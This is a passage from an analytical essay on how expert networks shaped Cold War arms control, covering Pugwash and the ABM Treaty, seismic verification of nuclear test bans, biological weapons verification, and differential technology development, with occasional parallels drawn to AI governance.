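Von Hippel credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government. They were well placed to do so because a small group, including Brezhnev, the prime minister Alexei Kosygin and the members of a commission on arms control, made the decisions that led to the treaty. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) notes that respect for scientists gave them privileged access to Soviet leaders, while American scientists had to compete with other groups to be heard.

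Historians can document several occasions when the case against missile defence could have reached Soviet leaders. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on missile defences and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and the leaders learned of the dispute. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the bilateral study group that December. The Soviet government also monitored its delegates, so it would have learned what the Americans were saying even if no scientist had lobbied for limits. But there is very little evidence that any scientist argued against missile defence directly to Brezhnev or Kosygin.

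In September 1972, Millionshchikov drafted a memorandum reviewing fifteen years of Pugwash for the governing body of the Academy of Sciences. Evangelista found the draft in the Academy's archive. It lists the ABM Treaty among the agreements that grew out of Pugwash proposals, but Millionshchikov had good reason to make his own programme look useful to his superiors. He also listed five other agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on placing nuclear weapons on the seabed, which is a lot to attribute to one series of conferences. The memorandum is easier to believe where it describes Pugwash more modestly, as a place where people who know the problems talk and can then unofficially inform the government bodies responsible.

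American testimony supports the same conclusion. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that the historian Paul Rubinson's survey of research on Pugwash cites people closely involved in the negotiations who credited the conferences directly. Negotiators can say where they first heard an idea, but they are less reliable on what their own government would have done without it, and even less so on what the other side's would have done.

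Kosygin's behaviour in 1967 fits poorly with the expert account. He met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, from 23 to 25 June, while he was in the United States to address the United Nations on the Middle East crisis (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020). McNamara argued that Soviet defences would oblige the United States to build more missiles. Kosygin angrily rejected this and, as McNamara remembered it, insisted that defence was moral and offence immoral. More than three years after Udaipur, Soviet scientists had either not reached their prime minister or not convinced him.

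A year later, the Soviet government announced that it was ready to discuss limits on both missiles and defences. Soviet officials then argued on strategic grounds against missile defence, both in public and in private talks with the Americans. Evangelista points out that they adopted this argument while their own scientists were pressing it. This is good evidence that they had come to understand the argument, but they may have repeated it mainly because they knew the Americans would respond to it.

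### Other reasons to sign

The strongest rival explanation is that Soviet leaders no longer thought missile defence would work. Soviet engineers first intercepted a ballistic missile in March 1961, over Kazakhstan. According to *Pravda told the truth* (Tigay, 2012), a study of missile defence in the Soviet press, lobbying by the marshals and support from the arms industry had already won most of the Politburo over to missile defence. But hitting one missile on a test range is much easier than stopping an attack by hundreds, and missiles that carried several warheads would make it harder still. If the leaders had abandoned the idea of a nationwide defence by 1970, they would have given up almost nothing by promising not to build one.

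If this explanation is right, the Soviet Union should have limited defences but kept building offensive weapons as fast as before. That is roughly what happened, and its stock of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972. A government that had fully accepted the theory of stable deterrence should also have been wary of large, accurate missiles that threatened the other side's silos, but the Soviet Union built many of them. However, the Soviet scientists said in their letter that the Americans had taught them that defences were futile as well as counterproductive. Doubts about the technology could therefore have come partly from Pugwash and partly from Soviet engineers' disappointing results.

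The Soviet Union may also have wanted to stop an American system. At the time of Glassboro, only the Soviet Union was deploying a missile defence, so it had the most to lose from a limit. Three months later, McNamara announced the American Sentinel system. On this view, Soviet interest in a limit should have followed American deployment decisions, whatever scientists were discussing at Pugwash. The timing is consistent with this, since Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko announced the Soviet change of position on 27 June 1968, three days after the Senate refused to delay Sentinel. The vote was too recent to have caused the decision by itself, but Soviet leaders had known for nine months that an American system was coming.

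Parity, meaning rough equality in long-range missiles, explains the treaty's timing better than the experts' influence does. A country that is far behind will not want to freeze the numbers, however good the argument for doing so. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in land-based missiles and could negotiate as an equal. Tigay compared the transcripts of the negotiations with articles in *Pravda* and *Izvestiia* and found that officials and newspapers gave much the same account, in which the treaty's equality mattered most. But parity does not explain why the two governments put their strictest limits on missile defences, since they could have shown their equality by limiting almost anything.

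The same is true of money and prestige. Missile defence was extremely expensive, and Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control success that would improve relations with Washington. Leaders with these motives would have agreed to limit whatever was costly and easiest to give up, with or without a theory of stability. The motives probably made the Soviet leaders receptive, but they would hardly have been enough if the leaders had still expected missile defence to protect the country. Evangelista accepts that parity, cost and the memory of the Second World War all favoured restraint, but does not think they decided the matter.

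American politics provides another explanation, and a much better documented one. In *The Double Game* (2018), the historian James Cameron argues that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon all concealed their real views on nuclear weapons. Nixon cared about superiority, but Congress and the public would no longer support the programmes needed to keep it, so he adopted the language of mutual vulnerability. If so, the American negotiating position should have depended on what Congress would fund.

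The Defense Department's support for limits on missile defense depended largely on what it expected Congress to fund. *The Purposes of Arms Control* reports that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted all twelve Safeguard sites and believed that American electronics and computing would produce a far better system than the Soviet one. By the autumn of 1969 they had concluded that Congress would pay for only two sites in the near future, so they began to support strict limits that would allow the Soviet Union no more than the United States. In the summer of 1970, after the Soviet side had accepted low limits in principle, the Senate debate suggested that Congress might fund more sites to protect missile silos. Laird and Packard regretted the offer of low limits, and in 1971 the Defense Department pressed for a treaty giving the United States four sites for every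 Soviet one.

The experts still had some indirect influence on these events, because their testimony had helped turn the Senate against missile defence. But Laird and Packard came to support limits without ever accepting that defences were destabilising.

Their behaviour also fits the view that arms control is competition by other means. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli 2024) observes that great powers have often used arms control to codify their advantages. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Green argues that American leaders never stopped competing for nuclear advantage, and used arms control to steer the competition towards technologies in which the United States was ahead. If so, officials should be expected to ask for unequal terms and keep their options open, and the Defense Department did both. After its four-to-one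 proposal, it suggested that the United States place thousands of small interceptors beside its silos while the Soviet Union kept a single site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equal terms.

Maurer shows that the competitors won concessions that were less visible. The treaty allowed research on new types of missile defence, though not tests of them, and let either party withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake. Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, could see the treaty as a lasting ban on a dangerous technology, while Laird saw it as a pause that would hold the Soviet Union back until Congress changed its mind. Competition explains these clauses better than the theory of stability does. It is less able to explain the central bargain, in which the United States gave up most of the field where the Pentagon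 thought the country had its greatest advantage.

The theory explains why nationwide defences were the main target. But it also implies that defending missile silos is safer than defending cities, so it doesn't explain why the treaty allowed each side to defend its capital. The obvious reason is that the Soviet Union already had a system around Moscow.

### Ideas and interests

Adler concedes a good deal to these explanations. In *The emergence of cooperation*, he says that political leaders select from the ideas experts offer and tend to choose those that fit their existing interests. This is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an account based on ideas and one based on interests will often predict the same treaty. Experts can still matter by developing the options that leaders choose from. Johnson wanted to avoid the cost of a missile defence race without looking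 weak. A treaty that limited both countries, with a respectable theory behind it, met that need, but he could not have chosen it if nobody had worked it out.

Adler also describes the spread of these ideas to the Soviet Union as a form of American hegemony. The United States had the stronger community of civilian strategists and defined the problem that both governments then discussed. The Americans came to Pugwash with a finished argument about missile defence and set about convincing the others, which makes it hard to see those discussions as a meeting of equals looking for the truth.

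Later negotiations support Adler on this point. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron 2025) examines the talks that produced the START I treaty of 1991. Both governments justified their demands by appealing to strategic stability, but they disagreed about what it meant in practice. Cameron concludes that the American version prevailed, and that the United States used it to tip the nuclear balance in its favour. The two sides still had different interests despite sharing the concept, and the United States, which had developed it, used it more effectively.

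Whether the two governments would have signed the treaty without the experts depends on which experts are meant. Without Pugwash, McNamara would still have lectured Kosygin at Glassboro, and American negotiators would still have spent two and a half years explaining their position. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to agree. But it is hard to see who other than the American arms controllers would have proposed limits on a weapon so popular with the armed services. Cost might have led the two countries to a temporary pause, but probably not to a permanent ban on nationwide systems. The experts' influence in Washington therefore seems to have mattered more to the treaty than their influence in Moscow.

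A rough calculation shows how uncertain the Soviet half is. Suppose there is an even chance that Soviet leaders had already written off missile defence and would have signed anyway. If they had not, they needed the stability argument, but there may also be an even chance that they would have picked it up from American officials alone. The probability that Soviet scientists made the difference is then ½ × ½, or one in four. Both inputs are guesses. Someone who trusts Evangelista's view that there was still real optimism about missile defence in Moscow would lower the chance that leaders had written it off, which could raise the answer to one in two at most. A higher answer would also require doubting that American officials could have got the argument across on their own.

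### What one success can show

Organisers and funders of Track II dialogue make several claims for it, and the Pugwash case supports some much better than others.

| Claim about Track II dialogue | Support from Pugwash and the ABM Treaty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It produces new policy ideas | None | The Americans brought the idea with them |
| It changes participants' views | Strong | Millionshchikov and others came to accept the case for limits |
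| Their views would not have changed otherwise | Weak | A few Soviet citizens reached the same view without attending |
| Participants change government policy | Weak | They had access to leaders, but almost no record survives of what they said |
| It builds confidence through shared information and personal ties | None for information, strong for ties | Scientists came to trust one another, but the governments did not use Pugwash to reveal their plans |
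| It leads to solutions that benefit both sides | Weak | Relations improved, but the treaty had little direct effect on the number of weapons |

These grades come from a single case that people study because it seems to have worked. Suppose that scientists held talks on twenty weapons problems and had no influence, while governments signed agreements on five of them for their own reasons. A historian who looked only at those five would find that experts had recommended each agreement before it was signed. Millionshchikov's list of six agreements has this weakness. Evangelista's book does better because it covers nuclear testing and conventional forces as well as missile defence, and follows them under several Soviet leaders. Abrams (2001), in a review also titled *Unarmed Forces*, credits the book with comparing the activists' role with alternative explanations for each major development.

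Missing records make the problem worse. According to notes of a 1994 conversation (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, published by Russian Peace and Democracy), Evangelista had worked in the Soviet archives and found less there than one might hope. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that the conferences were private and the organisation was complicated. A secretive government might leave no trace of advice that mattered, so a lack of archival evidence is only weak evidence against the scientists' influence. It also means that those who credit the scientists have to rely on memoirs and the order of events.

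Pugwash is a single case, so it can help show how unofficial talks influence governments, but not how often they succeed. It shows that such talks can carry a complicated argument between hostile countries, that this may take years of repeated contact, and that it helps if the participants already have access to their leaders.

Statistical research has hardly begun to answer this question. One analysis found that Track II diplomacy was associated with a better chance of an effective outcome in negotiations. The analysis was observational, no further analyses have supported it, and its measures may not capture what matters. Governments whose relations are improving are more likely both to permit unofficial talks and to sign agreements, so talks and agreements would be correlated even if the talks had no effect. A more convincing study would identify every sustained dialogue between rival powers,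 including the forgotten ones, and compare disputes that had a dialogue with similar disputes that did not.

Funders may reasonably care more about the occasional large success than about the average result, especially as the talks were cheap. Karnofsky reports that the American Pugwash group estimated its needs for 1963 at $50,000, or about $410,000 in 2019 money, and usually got by on roughly half that. Even a small chance of helping bring about the ABM Treaty would look like good value at that price. Karnofsky doubts such bargains still exist, because philanthropists now have far more money and would be unlikely to leave an influential series of conferences between top scientists so short of funds.

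## Can experts settle disputes over verification?

Verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement comply with it. Experts ought to have more influence here than anywhere else in arms control, because they can measure things such as whether a seismometer in Norway picks up a small explosion in Kazakhstan. A Soviet physicist and an American one with the right instruments should get the same answer, whereas neither can measure whether leaving cities undefended keeps the peace.

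Even with that answer, a government considering whether to sign still has to decide how much cheating it could miss without coming to harm, and how much of its own territory it will open to inspectors in return.

### Why inspection is hard to agree on

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections must reveal enough to make cheating likely to fail, but not so much that the inspecting country gains a serious military advantage. For example, inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. An agreement that depends on inspectors is possible only if some level of inspection meets both conditions.

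Their model gives the minimum level. Suppose that country A monitors country B, which might secretly build a banned weapon. Leaving aside the discount that both apply to the future, B gains nothing by cheating when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that A detects the work. S is the value the deal creates, which A can use to reward B and withdraw if B cheats. G is what B would gain from the weapon, compared with its position after punishment, and k is the cost of the work. With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 120 and k = 1, the right side is 11 and the left side is 2 + 18τ, so A must have at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting the work.

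The maximum level depends on A's own temptation to exploit what it learns about B's forces. The more A learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and B can't rely on A to ignore that information.

A better instrument can improve detection while exposing fewer military secrets. Suppose satellites alone give A a 20 per cent chance of detecting a banned missile. Each yearly visit to B's factories adds 5 percentage points but exposes 10 units of secrets, and B can safely expose only 40. A sensor at the factory gate that detects only whether a departing missile is of the banned type would add 25 points and expose 5 units.

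| Method | Visits A needs to reach 50 per cent | Visits B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and visits | 6 | 4 | No |
| Satellites, visits and a gate sensor | 1 | 3 | Yes |

Neither government has become more trusting. American negotiators devised a sensor of roughly this kind for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They had earlier proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but the Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. Satellites had already made the 1972 limits on missile launchers possible without inspectors, because each side could count the other's silos from satellite images.

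The same reasoning explains some failures. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, but not aircraft or armies. Checking compliance with limits on those would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how weak its forces were. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after it had suspended its banned weapons programmes. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him.

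Coe and Vaynman assume, however, that both governments know how well the monitoring works. In the dispute over nuclear testing, the experts could not agree on how well it worked.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout had made a ban on nuclear tests a popular cause. The United States wanted a system of controls before it signed anything, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 Eisenhower proposed a meeting of experts and called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the Soviet side took this to mean that a treaty would follow. The Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

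Khrushchev had at first refused because he considered a test ban a political matter. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that the experts would treat detection as "a purely scientific technical matter" and would probably need no political guidance. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The delegates soon agreed that they could detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. Underground tests were a much harder problem, and the only data came from one American explosion of 1.7 kilotons, about a ninth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The main difficulty was telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in all directions, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards. An earthquake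 should produce a downward first movement at some of them. This method requires a clear signal at several stations, so the number of stations needed depends on the smallest explosion that governments want to identify.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young Americans, including Harold Brown, who later helped negotiate the ABM Treaty, calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. His network would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more, but few of one kiloton. The conference recommended a system based on his proposal.

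Estimates of how many events this network would leave unidentified ranged from 20 to 100 a year, and somebody would have to inspect the sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported that a team might have to search 40 to 80 square miles each time. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection. The Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The experts had agreed on a detection system but left open how to respond to what it found.

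### How the agreement came apart

Diplomats began negotiating on 31 October 1958. The United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada that month, and in January 1959 its delegates told the Soviet side that the results were discouraging, because the network would reliably identify explosions of about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions.

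Physicists at RAND then produced a theory of how a country could hide a nuclear test. If a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock springs back instead of deforming permanently, and much less energy travels outwards as seismic waves. They calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like one kiloton. An American panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it.

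Scientists from both sides met again in November 1959 to examine the new data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), followed their arguments through the transcripts. They disagreed about the American seismographs and about whether to count readings from distances at which seismic waves arrive faintly. They also fitted different equations to the relation between an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y, and its seismic magnitude, M:

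- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The equations give similar magnitudes for a 20-kiloton explosion, 4.95 and 5.07, but for one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, this gap greatly affected estimates of how many earthquakes a year would be larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000, while the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000.

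Every scientist took his own country's side, but Barth found no evidence that they were following orders. The Americans had no instructions to disagree, and nothing in the official records shows that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. Hans Bethe, who wanted a test ban, presented the cavity theory together with Albert Latter, who opposed one. More likely, the evidence from a few explosions left plenty of room for judgement, and each side judged doubtful points in light of what its government feared. Although these scientists shared a discipline, in practice they lacked the common tests of validity that Haas's definition requires.

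The optimists were closer to the truth. Romney had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that could be confused with explosions, but Richards and Zavales put the real number at about zero. The first-movement test worked badly because background noise often hides the start of a signal, but in the 1960s seismologists found a much better test using surface waves. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are several times stronger. Cavities also proved hard to build. By 1965 an American project had spent more than $3.2 million preparing for a 100-ton test without starting on the cavity.

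### From twenty inspections to a partial ban

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons, and to hold roughly twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government accepted the threshold but not the inspection quota. Magnitude 4.75 later proved to correspond to only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site, so the treaty would have restricted Soviet testing far more than the Americans supposed.

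Research then narrowed the gap. New earthquake records cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above the threshold from 100 a year to about 40. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic recording stations, or "black boxes", and both governments took up the idea. The black box was a joint invention, unlike the case against missile defence. By early 1963 the United States was asking for eight to ten inspections and at least seven black boxes, while the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections and three boxes.

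Seismology could not settle the remaining difference. Suppose that instruments left twelve doubtful events a year in the Soviet Union, about what American officials expected, that one was a secret test, and that inspectors always recognised a test site when they reached one. Inspecting three events at random would find the test one time in four, while inspecting eight would find it two times in three. If four of the twelve were tests, three inspections would find at least one about three times in four. Whether those odds would deter the Soviet government or satisfy the US Senate was a political judgement.

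Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a comprehensive ban even if he and Khrushchev agreed on the number of inspections. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each country could monitor with its own equipment. The treaty contained no verification system. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, after Kennedy had promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff a large underground testing programme. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

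The American experts' pessimism about verification probably weakened Kennedy's position in the Senate on a comprehensive test ban. But Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, and no ban followed, which suggests that the pessimism was not the only obstacle. Muskie complained in the Congressional Record in 1973 that experts had documented great progress in detection while official policy still required inspections. Many officials and weapons scientists wanted to keep testing, and they could cite doubts about verification as a respectable reason. Coe and Vaynman's model does not cover this situation well, because it treats arming as a burden that both governments would like to avoid.

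### Building the network before the treaty

In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a seismic monitoring system. Ola Dahlman, a Swedish scientist who chaired the group, describes its work in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013). By 1978 the group had settled on the basic design, with more than fifty stations around the world, a system for exchanging data and international centres to process it. It then spent years testing whether the design worked.

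Seventy-five stations in 37 countries reported data to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington in 1984. A 1991 test added digital data and a centre in Canberra. The final test began in 1995 and involved 60 countries, with one centre in Washington. Soviet and American experts could work together on these tests even when relations were poor, and the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts adopted its 1984 report unanimously, according to its *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament*.

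The group had several advantages over the scientists of 1959. It had only two chairmen in twenty years, and its members could wait for better equipment. They also collected data together, so nobody had to accept figures that the other side had produced alone. Most importantly, the group's work did not commit governments to negotiate, so a favourable finding did not oblige anyone to stop testing. This made agreement easier, but it also meant that the group could work for years without bringing a ban any closer.

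To speed things up, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986 to place three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. In July NRDC scientists installed what the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. In its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), NRDC put the first year's cost at $2.4 million and expected the permanent instruments, in boreholes 300 feet deep, to detect explosions of a few tons.

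The Soviet government had resisted foreign monitoring for decades, so its consent was more informative than the seismic data. It evidently now thought instruments near the test site would do its security little harm. The Reagan administration was less welcoming. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the planned sites in Nevada only if they also watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of an American device for measuring yields. The administration wanted better checks on an existing 150-kiloton limit, while the NRDC wanted to prove that a complete ban was verifiable.

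In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to block funding for one year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. The NRDC credited its project with persuading important moderates, though it had an interest in saying so. Congress dropped the measure a few weeks later, just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland.

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996 and took the seismic part of its monitoring system largely from the Group of Scientific Experts. The plan has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, about as many in total as the Geneva experts wanted in 1958. Other stations detect sound in the air and the oceans or sample the air for radioactive material. By November 2021 the treaty's preparatory organisation had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear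 Test Ban*. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

The treaty also avoids the 1958 quarrel over who decides what a signal means. Its technical staff collect and process data, but member states, rather than foreign experts, judge whether anyone has broken the rules. A country without its own seismologists will struggle to make that judgment.

The treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. In a June 2026 document from the CTBTO Youth Group (2026), the preparatory organisation described entry into force as a future event. The monitoring network already works, since countries can run stations and share data without a binding ban. On-site inspections, which were much disputed around 1960, cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

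### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons but has no verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to study possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The experts examined 21 measures, including declarations, satellite surveillance, interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) concluded by consensus that no single measure could reliably distinguish banned from permitted work, but that some would strengthen the convention and combinations could do more.

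That finding was much weaker than it might appear. The Geneva experts of 1958 had given a probability of identifying explosions of a stated yield. The biological experts did not say how likely any combination was to catch a secret programme, so a government could accept their report and still reject any particular system. The experts did have some encouraging evidence from trial inspections that Britain, and the Netherlands with Canada, had held at a pharmaceutical plant and a vaccine facility. Those governments reported that the visits had not compromised commercial secrets. But they had arranged the trials themselves, at sites where nobody was trying to hide a weapon.

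A new negotiating group followed. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, called for measures that were reliable but also as non-intrusive as possible. It included both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions but did not indicate how to meet them together. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. The negotiators' last draft still had more than 1,000 passages in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, then wrote his own compromise text.

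The United States rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001, saying it would be ineffective. American officials also worried about exposing secret work on biological defence, and drug and biotechnology companies feared the theft of commercial information. The negotiations collapsed. In December, the convention's members suspended their review conference because of a dispute over the negotiating group's future (Rissanen, 2002, *Left in Limbo*).

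The United States does not bear all the blame, because other major powers shared some of its concerns and the technical objection was serious. No innocent event produces the same seismic waves as a nuclear explosion, but the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a biological weapon, and the difference may lie in the quantity or the purpose. More sensitive instruments do not help much in telling the two uses apart, which is also a problem for anyone who hopes to verify limits on AI. Inspectors would have to look closely at records and staff, and would learn more of what companies and armies want to protect.

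Industry also made a difference. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments completed in the early 1990s, has detailed verification even though chemical plants also have civilian uses. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector quoted by Revill and colleagues, thought chemical companies had accepted it partly out of "historical guilt" over their role in chemical warfare. Biotechnology companies felt no such guilt and never accepted routine inspections. Verification is back on the agenda of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists it among the subjects for new measures.

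### When technical agreement led to political agreement

Governments acted on technical agreement when they already wanted the limit. They did so for atmospheric tests in 1963, intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and, briefly after the Cold War, a complete test ban. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the general point that the two sides must be open to a deal before it is worth working out how to enforce one. Experts can rarely create that willingness by improving an instrument. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals readier to limit their weapons. If so, experts seldom control the timing, and their best course is to have a tested system ready.

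Willingness to agree was not enough by itself. Eisenhower and Khrushchev both seem to have wanted a test ban in 1958, but their experts had agreed on a verification system using data from one underground explosion, and data from the next few cast doubt on it. The Group of Scientific Experts tested its proposals in joint trials over two decades, so new data were much less likely to undermine them. It also helped when the instruments recorded little except the banned activity, as seismometers do and the sensor at the missile factory did. Inspectors in a drug company's laboratory see much more than that.

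Even good monitoring does not determine how governments respond to a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on other countries' cheating because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The test-ban network's record does not refute this argument. Its detection of North Korea's tests showed that the instruments worked, but North Korea never signed the treaty, so the case did not show whether governments would punish a member for cheating.

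## How can expert networks influence which technologies rivals develop first?

Governments often negotiate over a weapon only after they have paid for it, when an industry and a military service want to keep it. Experts can act earlier, because they choose research topics, advise the agencies that fund research and decide what to publish. They can use this influence to pursue differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this strategy in *Existential Risks* (2002).

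Bostrom argues that the order in which technologies are developed matters because bans are sometimes broken. If a technology has large commercial value and many independent states could develop it, somebody probably will. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for a self-replicating weapon, because a single violation could be fatal. Governments that can't prevent such a weapon may still be able to prepare vaccines, sensors and protective equipment before it spreads.

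In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) made the idea more practical by proposing to change the relative timing of innovations to reduce a specific risk. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as a lock on a bomb does. Defensive technologies limit the harm without changing its source, as vaccines do. Substitutes do the same job as the dangerous technology with less risk. The approach depends on foreseeing what a technology will do and changing when it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible.

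### What a year is worth

If a dangerous technology arrives two years before its safeguard, and each unprotected year carries a 3 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk over the two years is about 5.9 per cent (1 − 0.97²). Bringing the safeguard forward by a year, or delaying the dangerous technology by a year, would cut the risk to 3 per cent. Speeding up both by the same amount would not change the risk, because it depends only on the gap between them.

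These invented numbers are for a perfect safeguard. If the safeguard removed only half of the yearly risk, the chance of a disaster within ten years would be 16.6 per cent if it arrived after two years and 15.3 per cent if it arrived after one. A safeguard that arrived after two years but removed three-quarters of the yearly risk would lower the chance to 11.4 per cent. Experts who rush out a poor safeguard may therefore do less good than those who take longer over a better one.

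The same arithmetic shows why a country might give a safeguard to its enemy. Suppose that countries A and B each have a 1.5 per cent chance each year of an accident that would harm both, and that the safeguard would otherwise reach both after two years.

| Who gets the safeguard a year early | Chance of disaster over the two years |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5.9 per cent |
| A only | 4.4 per cent |
| A and B | 3.0 per cent |

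A state gains as much from protecting a rival's technology against accidents and unauthorised use, which neither government wants, as from protecting its own. This doesn't apply to a deliberate attack by the rival.

### Why rivals find it hard to slow down

A country that slows down alone loses ground to its rival and may not reduce the danger, since the rival can carry on. For this reason, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect states to refuse limits on their own advanced AI unless they can check what others are doing. Bostrom's essay advises treating a development that helps attack and defence equally as neutral, unless a responsible country makes it. He considers it useful in that case because it increases the country's lead over potential enemies. Nearly every government considers itself responsible, so two rivals could both follow this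 advice and end up racing.

Experts disagree about whether a slower AI race would be safer. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how capable the other side's AI is, and that a faster, more transparent race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that fierce competition is already making companies cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which is a lot to expect of countries trying to win the race.

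Speeding up protective technologies avoids much of this trouble. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that this approach doesn't need everyone's consent. If ten funders each have a 20 per cent chance of seeing the value of a good safeguard, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one pays for it is 89 per cent. Harmful technologies are hard to stop for the same reason, because one mistaken developer is enough to create them. Sandberg also expects the approach to fail wherever people believe, rightly or wrongly, that one side's gain is the other's loss.

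### Passing on a safety design

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The idea grew out of a visit by members of Congress to NATO bases in Europe in late 1960. They found American nuclear bombs mounted on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off with one. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who travelled with them, took the problem to engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, and they developed a lock. Wiesner, by then Kennedy's science adviser, supported it. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO.

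American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, Schelling's friend at the Defense Department, described the American locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use the case as a precedent for AI. They report that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. They say this was possible because both governments saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

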